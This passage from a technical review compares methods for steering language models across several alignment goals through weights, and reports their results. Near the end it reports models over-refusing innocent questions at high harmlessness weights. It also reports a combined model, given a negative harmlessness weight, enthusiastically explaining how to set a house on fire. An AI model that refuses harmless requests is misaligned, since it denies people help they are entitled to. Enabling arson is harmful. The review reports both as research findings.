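The simplest approach is to write the weights in the prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), which begins each prompt with the name and weight of every goal, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". Multi-Objective Control (MOC), from *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses a numbered marker for each goal, followed by its weight. MI-EPO, from *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization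 via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), puts the names and weights after the user's message. MAESTRO (Lee and colleagues) gives the weights as percentages and adds a short description of each goal. Without the descriptions, the model covered less of the range at extreme weights.

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model the weights as continuous quantities, so the model doesn't have to interpret digits written as text. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. COS-DPO adds eight artificial embeddings in front of the prompt. Small networks turn the weight vector into a mask, which multiplies these embeddings entry by entry.

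Panacea, a method from 2024, puts the weights into the model's parameters instead. It uses low-rank adapters, which keep a layer's original matrix $W_0$ fixed and add a small trainable correction. In simplified form, each goal $i$ has its own trainable vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ in every layer, and the layer computes with

$$W_0 + s\sum_i w_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

plus terms that all the goals share, where $s$ is a scaling factor. A new weight vector changes the strength of each goal's correction without further training.

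### Asking for a score instead of a balance

Some of the earliest methods of this kind took target scores instead of weights. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B to follow labels such as "Helpfulness: 5". Weights sum to one, so a user who asks for more of one goal accepts less of another. With target scores, a user can ask for the top score on every goal, even if no response achieves it, or for a moderate score that a response should not exceed.

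Controllable Preference Optimization (CPO) first fine-tunes the model on responses labelled with their own scores. It then applies DPO to 120,000 pairs, choosing the preferred response by

$$R = \sum_i \omega_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the user sets a target } c_i,\\ p_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the response's score on goal $i$, and the developer chooses the constants $\omega_i$ and $\lambda_i$. If the user sets a target of 6 for honesty and none for helpfulness, with $\omega_i = 0.5$ and $\lambda_i = 1$, the totals for the cover letters from the background section are 2.5 for A, 3.5 for B, 0 for C and 0.5 for D. The most honest letter, C, comes last, partly because it is more honest than the user requested.

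GPT-4 scored the trained models from 1 to 10 on a separate benchmark for each goal.

| Setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| CPO, "Helpfulness: 5" | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, "Honesty: 5" | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, "Harmlessness: 5" | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| CPO, a different label for each benchmark | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

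Each label produced the highest score on its own goal, which is good evidence of control over three goals. The reported average of 7.69 is harder to interpret because it combines each label's best score. A system could reach it only by recognising the kind of request and choosing the label accordingly. With one label throughout, CPO's best average was 6.71, the same as for Curry-DPO, a baseline that trains on the goals in stages.

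Rewards-in-Context (RiC), also from 2024, puts target reward values in the prompt. It fine-tunes a model on responses labelled with their rewards, then repeatedly generates new responses and trains on the good ones (rejection sampling). A user who has weights in mind needs a rule to convert them into target rewards, and Lee and colleagues note that this requires knowing the range of each reward in advance. Directional Preference Alignment, also from 2024, combines fine-tuning with rejection sampling too, but Gupta and colleagues class it with the methods that condition on the objective weights themselves.

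### Steady, even and wide control

Let $J_k(w)$ be the model's average score on goal $k$ when it receives the weights $w$. Control is steady if raising $w_k$ always raises $J_k$. Control is even if equal steps in $w_k$ change $J_k$ by similar amounts, and wide if $J_k$ changes a lot between the lowest and highest weights. Jiang and colleagues showed that even the optimal policy changes faster at some weights than at others, so perfectly even control isn't a realistic standard.

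The common summary measures don't test these properties directly. Besides hypervolume, researchers often report the weighted score $w^{\top} J(w)$, averaged over the weightings they test. Lee and colleagues also report the lowest weighted score and the gap between the highest and lowest. The table shows these measures for three imaginary systems that write the cover letters at helpfulness weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

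| System | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes A, B, C as the weight falls | 55 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Writes C, B, A (controls reversed) | 55 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Always writes B | 42 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 |

As before, hypervolume does not detect the reversed controls. The average weighted score does, but the system with no control still scores nearly 90% as high as the one that works. The gap even ranks the system with no control first. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise reading the gap together with the other results.

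The next table compares the designs of the five main experiments.

| Method | Language model | Goals | Weightings tested | Weightings in training | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COS-DPO | GPT-2, Alpaca-7B | 2 | 11 | Random | Loss on labelled pairs |
| MO-ODPO | PaLM 2 XXS and XS | 2 | 11 | Random, from the same 11 | Training reward models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| MOC | Llama 2 7B | 2 | 11, plus four new sets | The first 11 | Reward models |
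| MI-EPO | Alpaca-7B, Qwen3-8B | 2 and 3 | 11 and 13 | Random | Reward models |
| MAESTRO | Llama 2 7B | 2 and 3 | 11 and 13 | Random, adjusted during training | Training reward models and others |

When the training weightings were drawn at random from a continuous range, they included some close to the test weightings but probably not the exact ones.

### One training step of MO-ODPO

Each MO-ODPO step begins with a random weight vector. Gupta and colleagues round the weights to one decimal place, which leaves 11 possibilities for two goals. Suppose the draw is 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The training program adds these weights to a prompt from the dataset, and the current model generates two responses. A separate reward model for each goal scores both responses on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. The reward models receive the original prompt without the weights, so the weights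 can't affect the individual scores.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Response 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Response 1 has the higher total under the weights drawn, so it becomes the preferred response $y_w$, and response 2 becomes the rejected response $y_l$. The model then takes one step on the DPO loss, with the weights as part of its input:

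$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w \mid x, w) - s(y_l \mid x, w)\big).$$

The implicit reward $s(y \mid x, w)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio. The top of the ratio is the probability that the model in training gives to $y$ when it sees the weights, and the bottom is the probability that the reference policy gives to $y$ without them.

The same two responses would swap labels under weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The label switches at a helpfulness weight of about 0.56 and stays the same for every weight above that, so this pair can't teach the model the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. The model has to learn finer distinctions from many pairs whose labels switch at different weights. When one response is better on both goals, the label never switches, and the pair contains no information about how to use the weights.

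COS-DPO handles disagreements between goals differently, by minimising the weighted sum of their DPO losses on a fixed dataset. Each goal's preference therefore counts according to its weight, as in DPO loss weighting.

COS-DPO also lets the user change $\beta$ after training. The loss depends on $\beta$ only through its product with the change in log-probability, so multiplying $\beta$ by $c$ divides the ideal change by $c$. Ren and colleagues imitate training with the new value by mixing the two models' scores:

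$$\log \pi_{c\beta} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big)\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{c}\log \pi_{\beta},$$

up to normalisation. With $c = 2$, the result is halfway between the reference policy and the trained one. This gives the user a second control, over how far the model departs from its starting point, but the system must run both models.

### Do the scores follow the weights?

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on Anthropic's dialogues, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the goals, and on Reddit summaries, with quality and factual consistency. The 11 average outcomes were spread evenly along the front and offered better trade-offs than RiC, reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt, and rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models. Averaging two specialist models trained with online DPO covered a wider range and reached higher scores on each individual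 goal, but its compromises between the goals were worse.

The reward models used in training produced those scores, so Gupta and colleagues also used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with each baseline's. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher. Both methods in each comparison used the same weights, either 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse. This is evidence that MO-ODPO's responses are better than the baselines', but not that its own responses differ noticeably between the two settings.

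He and colleagues explicitly tested the order of the outcomes. MOC uses reinforcement learning to maximise the weighted reward, with a penalty when the vector of average rewards is too far from the weight vector. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the penalty pulls the two average rewards towards 0.3 and 0.7. MOC therefore treats the weights partly as target scores, and a reward above its target counts as a deviation.

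A small game shows why this might help. An agent can catch fish or gather wood, and each item adds a point to one of two rewards. When He and colleagues trained separate agents on weighted sums, one reward tended to dominate, as the theory predicts for a nearly straight front. A single MOC agent produced mixtures that matched the weights.

On language tasks, they measured order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of outcomes is in the order of the weights.

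| Measure | Goals | MOC | RiC | Separate model per weighting | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | Humour, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's τ | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hypervolume | Humour, helpfulness | 14.2 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Hypervolume | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Average distance between outcomes | Humour, helpfulness | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
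| Average distance between outcomes | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.11 | 1.02 |

Most methods put the outcomes in nearly the right order. With 11 weightings there are 55 pairs, so rewarded soups' τ of 0.96 means that one pair was out of order, and RiC's 0.78 means that six were. But τ measures only order, so a model whose behaviour barely changed could still score 1. He and colleagues also ranked outcomes by the angle of the reward vector, not by each goal's score, so a perfect τ doesn't prove that raising a goal's weight raised its score. For example, if the two rewards go from 4 and 4 to 3 and 2, the angle turns towards the first goal even though its reward has fallen.

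MOC's clearer advantage is range. Its outcomes were further apart on average than those of the baseline with separate models. The baseline covered only five weightings, which limits its hypervolume but should increase its average distance. If outcomes lay along a straight line in proportion to the weights, those five would be 0.48 of the line's length apart on average, compared with 0.40 for MOC's 11.

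COS-DPO's results come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | GPT-2 hypervolume | GPT-2 training time | Alpaca-7B hypervolume | Alpaca-7B training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model per weighting | 0.177 | 4.2 h | 0.1687 | 26.2 h |
| Averaged specialists | 0.184 | 0.8 h | 0.1427 | 4.8 h |
| COS-DPO | 0.194 | 0.4 h | 0.1689 | 2.4 h |

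On the larger model, COS-DPO matched the hypervolume of 11 separate models in about an eleventh of the training time. However, these hypervolumes are based on the loss on preference labels for existing responses. They show that the weights changed which of two given responses the model favoured, but they don't measure the text the model would write.

### When different weights give similar answers

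Xie and colleagues found that MO-ODPO's scores varied widely even when the weights stayed the same, and that the distributions for different weights overlapped heavily. Evenly spaced averages can hide this overlap. A user who raises the weight on helpfulness and asks again could easily get a less helpful answer.

MI-EPO, from July 2026, adds a loss that makes responses depend more on the weights. Suppose the model wrote response $y$ after receiving weights $w$. The training program draws another weight vector $w'$ at random and uses

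$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y \mid x, w) - s(y \mid x, w')\big),$$

where $s$ is the implicit reward under each weighting, with its own small value of $\beta$. Only the second term has a gradient, so training makes $y$ less probable under $w'$. This increases a lower bound on the mutual information between the weights and the response, a measure of how much the response reveals about the weights. The loss doesn't use any scores. It would reward a different greeting for each weighting just as much as a real change in helpfulness, so the DPO part of the training has to supply the right direction.

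The following table compares MI-EPO with MO-ODPO. Dispersion measures how much the scores vary at fixed weights, and lower is better.

| Test | Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, two goals | MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Alpaca-7B, two goals | MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, two goals | MO-ODPO | 1.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, two goals | MI-EPO | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
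| Qwen3-8B, three goals | MO-ODPO | 3.12 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, three goals | MI-EPO | 5.84 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Dispersion is the determinant of the scores' covariance matrix, which for two goals grows with the fourth power of the overall spread, so a small change in spread produces a much larger change in dispersion. The fall from 0.62 to 0.29 corresponds to a drop of about 17% in each goal's standard deviation, if both fell by the same proportion and the correlation between the two goals' scores stayed the same. On Qwen3-8B the equivalent reduction is about 2%.

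The comparison may also reflect a difference other than the new loss. Xie and colleagues describe MI-EPO without that loss as equivalent to MO-ODPO. But MO-ODPO, as Gupta and colleagues define it, picks one winner by weighted score, while MI-EPO adds up a separate DPO loss for each goal and so counts votes too. In the worked example, the sum of MI-EPO's DPO losses is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 0.85 in favour of response 1, whereas MO-ODPO keeps widening the gap. An experiment that removed only the new loss from MI-EPO would separate the effects of the two changes.

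MO-ODPO can also fail to make a model respond to the weights. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it on Llama 2 7B, the outcomes for all weightings stayed close together. They tried three learning rates, three distributions of training weights and two values of $\beta$. Training for up to four epochs improved the scores slightly but didn't spread them out. They suggest that MO-ODPO depends on how well the starting model can already vary its behaviour, since the model learns about the weights from a pair only if one response is better on one goal and the other response is better on another.

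That is plausible, but model size and the use of adapters can't be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues also used low-rank adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the outcomes of their version of MO-ODPO spread out more, despite the overlap. They first fine-tuned the model on prompts that contained weights, which may have helped it read them. Training time may matter too. In the original experiments, MO-ODPO's outcomes were close together after one epoch and spread out with further training, while RiC's spread out early and then stopped improving.

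### Which weights to train on

The training weights usually come from a Dirichlet distribution. With two goals and a concentration parameter $\alpha$ of 1, all weightings are equally likely. Values below 1 favour extreme weights, and values above 1 favour nearly equal ones.

Gupta and colleagues found that the best $\alpha$ depended on the goals. On the dialogues, a low $\alpha$ produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On the summaries, a high $\alpha$ made the outcomes cluster around a single point. They used 1.0 for the dialogues and 0.7 for the summaries. Lee and colleagues also found that the best setting differed between pairs of goals on the same dialogue dataset. Of the three values they tried, 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

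MAESTRO, published in October 2026, adjusts the distribution during training. Each goal has its own parameter $\alpha_i$, which starts at 1. In every round, the current model answers eight prompts with random weights, and the program estimates $g_i$, the effect that raising $\alpha_i$ would have on the average weighted score. It then updates

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This moves the distribution towards weights on which the model scores badly. The model then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, using PPO on the weighted reward.

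A model's weighted score can be low at some weights even when it doesn't need more training there. The best possible weighted score is a convex function of the weights, so it is often lowest in the middle. For the cover letters, it is 7.6 or 7.8 near the ends and 6.5 at equal weights. MAESTRO's rule could therefore favour balanced weights even when the model can't do any better at them. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible score would avoid this, but that score is unknown during training.

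Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with other methods over five training seeds. The table shows the averages for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, and for quality and faithfulness on Reddit summaries. Bone Soups is a variant of rewarded soups.

| Method | BeaverTails: hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | Summaries: hypervolume | Average weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
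| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.65 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.48 | 0.60 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's lead is much larger than the variation between seeds. Training MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours, compared with about 20 for RiC or Panacea and 102 for 11 separate models. On the summaries, MAESTRO leads Bone Soups in hypervolume by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Panacea has the highest average weighted score there but the lowest hypervolume, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

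Some collapse comes from the goals rather than the method, because no choice of training weights can create a trade-off that the goals don't contain. Lee and colleagues checked how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, the rankings matched on 26% of pairs, a strong conflict. For summary quality and faithfulness, they matched on 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With an alternative reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's outcomes collapsed to a single point, and even separately trained models spread out only slightly.

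### Three or more goals

With three goals, raising one weight lowers at least one other, so a test of steady control must specify how the other weights change. The 13 weightings that Xie and colleagues used include such a test. For each goal, five of them raise its weight from 0.2 to 1 and split the rest equally between the other two goals. Plotting each goal's score across its five weightings would show whether control is steady, but hypervolume and the average weighted score combine results from all 13. MI-EPO's three-goal hypervolume is nearly twice MO-ODPO's, so it reaches better combinations of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, but this doesn't show that each weight reliably changes its own goal's score. Lee and colleagues likewise report that MAESTRO covers more of the three-goal space than RiC and the methods that average parameters.

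Adding goals also makes it harder to cover the possible weightings. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two goals, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Ren and colleagues tested COS-DPO with five goals, but they used a small network to rank search results. Its hypervolume, measured from 11 points, was 24% higher than that of separately trained models. This suggests that conditioning on weights can work with five goals, but the experiment did not test whether a language model would write suitable text for each combination.

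The KL penalty also becomes a greater obstacle with more goals. In the formula for a policy that ignores the weights, each reward has a coefficient of $1/(M\beta)$, where $M$ is the number of goals, while a specialist trained on one goal has $1/\beta$. With three goals, the penalty on the part of the model's behaviour that doesn't respond to the weights is therefore three times as strong relative to each reward. Dividing $\beta$ by $M$ would correct for this. Lee and colleagues got better fronts when they did this with two goals, but they also let the policy drift further before a separate limit took effect, which may explain part of the gain.

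### New weights, new goals and other scorers

He et al. tested MOC on four random sets of weightings not in its training set. Its scores still followed the weights and were better than RiC's in most cases. Training had included the extremes and every step of 0.1 between them, so the model only had to interpolate.

In a harder test, Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness, then prompted it to balance humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. The trained model covered four to five times the range of the starting model with the same prompts, so it had apparently learned something general about following stated weights. The starting model's small range also shows that instructions alone were not enough.

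They then rescored the existing responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO kept its lead, but RiC's results collapsed, which suggests that RiC had overfitted to the reward models it was trained with. On Anthropic's dialogues, the new scores also exposed a failure in every method. When harmlessness had a high weight, the models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model gave these refusals high harmlessness scores, but the new one gave them low scores. In the upper half of the weight range, increasing the harmlessness weight made the responses worse on both goals, according to the new reward models. The problem did not appear on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and a refusal is usually appropriate.

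## Experiments: combining separately trained models at inference

A weight-conditioned model has to learn how the goal weights should affect its output. An alternative is to train a specialist for each goal without any weights, then use the weights as coefficients when combining the specialists. New weights then require no further training, and they always enter the calculation. It is uncertain whether the combined model behaves like one trained for those weights.

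### Averaging parameters or probabilities

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the parameters. They start from one fine-tuned model and train a copy of it on each reward. If $\theta_i$ stands for all the parameters of specialist $i$, the combined model has parameters

$$\theta_w = \sum_i w_i \theta_i.$$

The result is an ordinary model of the original size, so it runs as fast as one specialist.

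Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from Shi and colleagues, keeps the specialist models separate and runs all of them to generate each token. It takes a weighted average of their next-token log-probabilities, which amounts to applying the weighted geometric mean from the theory section one token at a time.

Suppose a partly written cover letter ends with "I have used Python for several". The helpfulness model has weight 0.7 and the honesty model has weight 0.3. The probabilities are invented.

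| Next token | Helpfulness model | Honesty model | Weighted geometric mean | Rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| years | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.241 | 0.41 |
| months | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.227 | 0.39 |
| weeks | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.115 | 0.20 |

The entry for "years" is $0.70^{0.7} \times 0.02^{0.3} = 0.241$. An ordinary average would give "years" 50% and "months" 23%. The geometric mean gives "months" a higher probability than the ordinary average does because neither model gives it a very low probability.

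Shi and colleagues always take the most probable token, which here is "years". As the helpfulness weight falls, the choice changes to "months" at about 0.68 and to "weeks" at about 0.48. Between those points, changing the weight does not change the word.

The table can't tell us what a model with averaged parameters would write. That depends on how the averaged parameters interact inside the network.

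### Why both methods are approximations

Parameter averaging would be exact if a network's output were a linear function of its parameters, but each layer multiplies the output of the one before. Shi and colleagues use a two-layer network with three goals to prove that averaging can fail. Each specialist has one parameter set to 1 in each layer, which adds 1 to the score of its preferred response. Averaging scales both layers by the specialist's weight, so it multiplies the score by the weight squared. With weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the three responses should score 0, 1/3 and 2/3, but they score 0, 1/9 and 4/9. No other averaging coefficients produce the right policy either.

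Rame and colleagues rely on the observation that models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually stay close enough for averaging their weights to work, a property called linear mode connectivity. In their version, the averaged model should score at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. They prove an approximate version of this only for a simplified case with quadratic rewards.

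Shi and colleagues show how fragile parameter averaging can be. They reversed the signs of two sets of attention parameters in one of two T5-large specialists. The two reversals cancel out, so the specialist's answers stayed the same, but the averaged model became noticeably worse. MOD uses only the specialists' outputs, so such a change can't affect it.

MOD has a different problem. The geometric mean gives the optimal policy for whole responses if the specialists are themselves optimal. Turning that policy into a rule for the next token $y_t$, after the words $y_{<t}$, gives

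$$\pi_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto C(y_{\le t}) \prod_i \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}.$$

The factor $C$ is the geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities for an ending of the response, summed over every possible ending. It equals 1 if the specialists agree completely about the rest of the response and is smaller if they disagree. MOD leaves $C$ out because computing it would require considering every possible ending.

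For example, suppose both specialists give each of two opening words a probability of one half. After the first word, they give the same probabilities to the rest of the response. After the second, each gives 99% probability to a different ending. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, $C$ is 1 for the first word and 0.29 for the second, so the exact policy chooses the first word 78% of the time. The token-by-token rule gives the two words equal probability, so it may start a response that has no ending to which both specialists give high probability.

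### How close rewarded soups come to retraining

Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on pairs of reward models and compared the averaged models, called rewarded soups, with models trained separately on weighted rewards. For summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike ordinary hypervolume. Rewarded soups scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for separate training. Rewarded soups therefore came close to the results of separate training while using two training runs instead of many.

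Their other language tasks provide less evidence about conflicting goals. The reward models for question answering, film reviews and assistant dialogues all scored responses for adequacy, and differed mainly in how their developers had built them.

In image captioning, Rame and colleagues tested how the averaging coefficient affected two measures of overlap with human captions. Apart from noise, each measure rose steadily with the weight on the model trained for it, one along a straight line and the other along a curve. Setting the coefficients to the user's weights was close to optimal. Averaging the two models' predictions worked better still, but doubled the compute needed to run them.

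### Do the weights steer the combined models?

Shi and colleagues tested MOD and rewarded soups on Llama 2 7B, with PPO specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Their results can be used for the three-goal check of steady control described in the previous section. Each column below shows the average reward for one goal as its weight increases and the other two goals split the remaining weight equally.

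| Weight on the goal | Helpfulness: MOD | Soups | Harmlessness: MOD | Soups | Humour: MOD | Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.73 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Every column rises at every step. This is good evidence of steady control over three goals, at least on average and as measured by the reward models used in training.

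The evidence that the blends are good compromises is weaker. Shi and colleagues report that MOD beats rewarded soups by 12.8% at equal weights (a weighted score of 0.44 against 0.39). MOD's average lead across all ten mixed weightings is 7.5%, though soups score higher on three of them, all with a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. But for each of the ten weightings, one of the three specialists has a higher weighted score than either blend. At equal weights, for example, the humour specialist scores 0.66.

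A user may still prefer a blend, because the humour specialist is slightly unhelpful and a weighted score doesn't reward balance. The specialists may also have drifted further from the reference policy, which the theory penalises but these scores don't include. But a user who wanted to maximise the weighted reward would do better to pick one specialist.

The same results conflict with Rame and colleagues' hypothesis that the averaged model should at least match the specialists' average scores. At equal weights, the specialists average 0.31 for harmlessness and 0.60 for humour, but the averaged model scores 0.22 and 0.46.

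On other tasks, MOD's front was generally better than that of rewarded soups. For Reddit summaries, MOD also generally beat models retrained for each weighting. Retraining optimises the weighted reward directly and should win if training works well, so this result suggests that the retrained models had not reached their optimum. In the safety tests, however, MODPO did slightly better than MOD.

Unlike parameter averaging, MOD can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination solved 45.1% of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. With equal weights it solved only 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models solved alone.

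Users with unrestricted access to the weights can make the combined model harmful. Shi and colleagues gave a harmlessness specialist a negative weight and a helpfulness specialist a weight above one. The combined model became more harmful than the helpfulness specialist alone and gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about setting fire to a house. A service that offers adjustable weights would need to restrict them to the intended range.

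### One model with a head for each goal

Running several complete models takes a lot of compute. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Multi-Action-Head DPO, in which all goals share one network and only the final layer, or head, is separate for each goal. A head turns the network's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Each preference pair trains the shared network and the head for its goal. At inference, the model averages the heads' scores using the user's weights.

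Because the heads are linear, the two approaches to combining models, averaging scores and averaging parameters, give the same result. Shen and colleagues measured 13% more latency and 7% more memory with two heads than with ordinary DPO. A system that used the same weights for a whole conversation could avoid most of this overhead by merging the heads once at the start.

On maths problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method's equally weighted heads scored 0.87 for how engaging the explanations were, while MODPO and averaged DPO specialists both scored 0.74. Accuracy was about the same for all three.

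The weights, however, had little effect. Moving all the weight from the accuracy head to the engagement head raised engagement from 0.867 to 0.884 and lowered accuracy from 0.735 to 0.727. The untrained model's engagement was 0.50, so training produced nearly all the improvement, whichever head the system used.

The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts where the helpfulness and honesty preferences disagreed. The helpfulness head scored 0.620 for helpfulness and 0.350 for honesty, while the honesty head scored 0.605 and 0.360. Each head did better on its own goal, but a user would struggle to notice the differences. On the full set of prompts, the honesty head was slightly more truthful than the truthfulness head. One likely reason the heads differ so little is that they share everything except the last layer, so all the goals shape the same internal state.

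Shen and colleagues got a much wider range of scores by searching during generation. Their system samples several candidates for the next step of an answer, and a separate reward model picks the best one. With the original maths model, a reward model trained for accuracy gave scores of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for engagement, while one trained for engagement gave 0.70 and 0.72. The search follows one chosen goal at a time, so it switches between goals rather than weighting them.

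### Letting the system adjust the weights as it writes

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD) tries to improve whichever goal is doing worst, instead of using weights set by the user. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and train a value function for each goal to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. The model samples 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each. RMOD then searches for the weights that make the predicted overall reward lowest, which puts more weight on the goals doing worst, and keeps the continuation with the highest value under those weights.

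The RMOD experiments used Gemma-2-2b-it and measured helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o as the judge, a response won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of the original model's response. RMOD won 59.1% of comparisons, and the same search with equal weights won 57.6%. If the judge saw the 1,024 prompts used in the main test, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so RMOD's lead could be chance. According to the reward models, RMOD had the best worst-case reward, while rewarded soups and MOD both did worse than the equal-weight search.

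Which goal RMOD treats as the worst depends on how the rewards are scaled. Adding a constant to one reward can change which goal gets the weight, which doesn't happen with fixed weights. RMOD is therefore useful only if a given score represents the same level of quality on every goal.

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, need neither specialists nor reward models. They run the same model with a different instruction for each goal, such as "use concise language", and treat each version as a specialist. The reward for goal $k$ is the logarithm of how much its instruction raises the probability of each token, multiplied by a constant and added up over the response so far. MATO then adjusts the user's starting weights:

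$$w_k \propto w_k^{\text{start}}\, e^{-R_k/\tau}.$$

Here $R_k$ is the accumulated reward and $\tau$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Finally, MATO combines the versions' probabilities with those from a prompt that contains all the goals, and exaggerates the difference from the model's normal behaviour.

The adjustment can override the user's preference. Suppose $\tau = 1$, the value Luo and colleagues use, the starting weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the rewards accumulated over all tokens written so far are 2 and 1. The new weights are then 0.46 and 0.54. With these starting weights, a lead of only 0.85 in accumulated reward for the first objective makes the two weights equal.

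In the main test, each of 945 requests came with four equally weighted preferences. On Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o rated 73% of MATO's responses acceptable on all four preferences, compared with 68% for OPAD, the best competing method on that measure, and 66% for a prompt that listed the preferences. On Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75%, 74% and 70%.

A second test varied the weights on humour and helpfulness. Listing the weights in the prompt produced high rewards but poorly spread outcomes, and MATO spread the outcomes better. The trained methods, including MOD and RiC, produced smooth, evenly spread fronts but lower rewards, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the training and test data.

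### What each design costs

The next table assumes $N$ goals. The times for MOD, MATO and the conditioned model come from Luo and colleagues, whose conditioned model was RiC.

| Design | Models to train | Models in memory | Model runs per token | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | $N$ | 1 after averaging | 1 | Same as one model |
| MOD | $N$ | $N$, or one with $N$ adapters | $N$ | 0.12 s per token |
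| Multi-Action-Head DPO | 1 with $N$ heads | 1 with $N$ heads | 1 | 13% more latency with two heads |
| MATO | 0 | 1 | $N+2$ | 0.16 s per token |
| Weight-conditioned model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 s per token |

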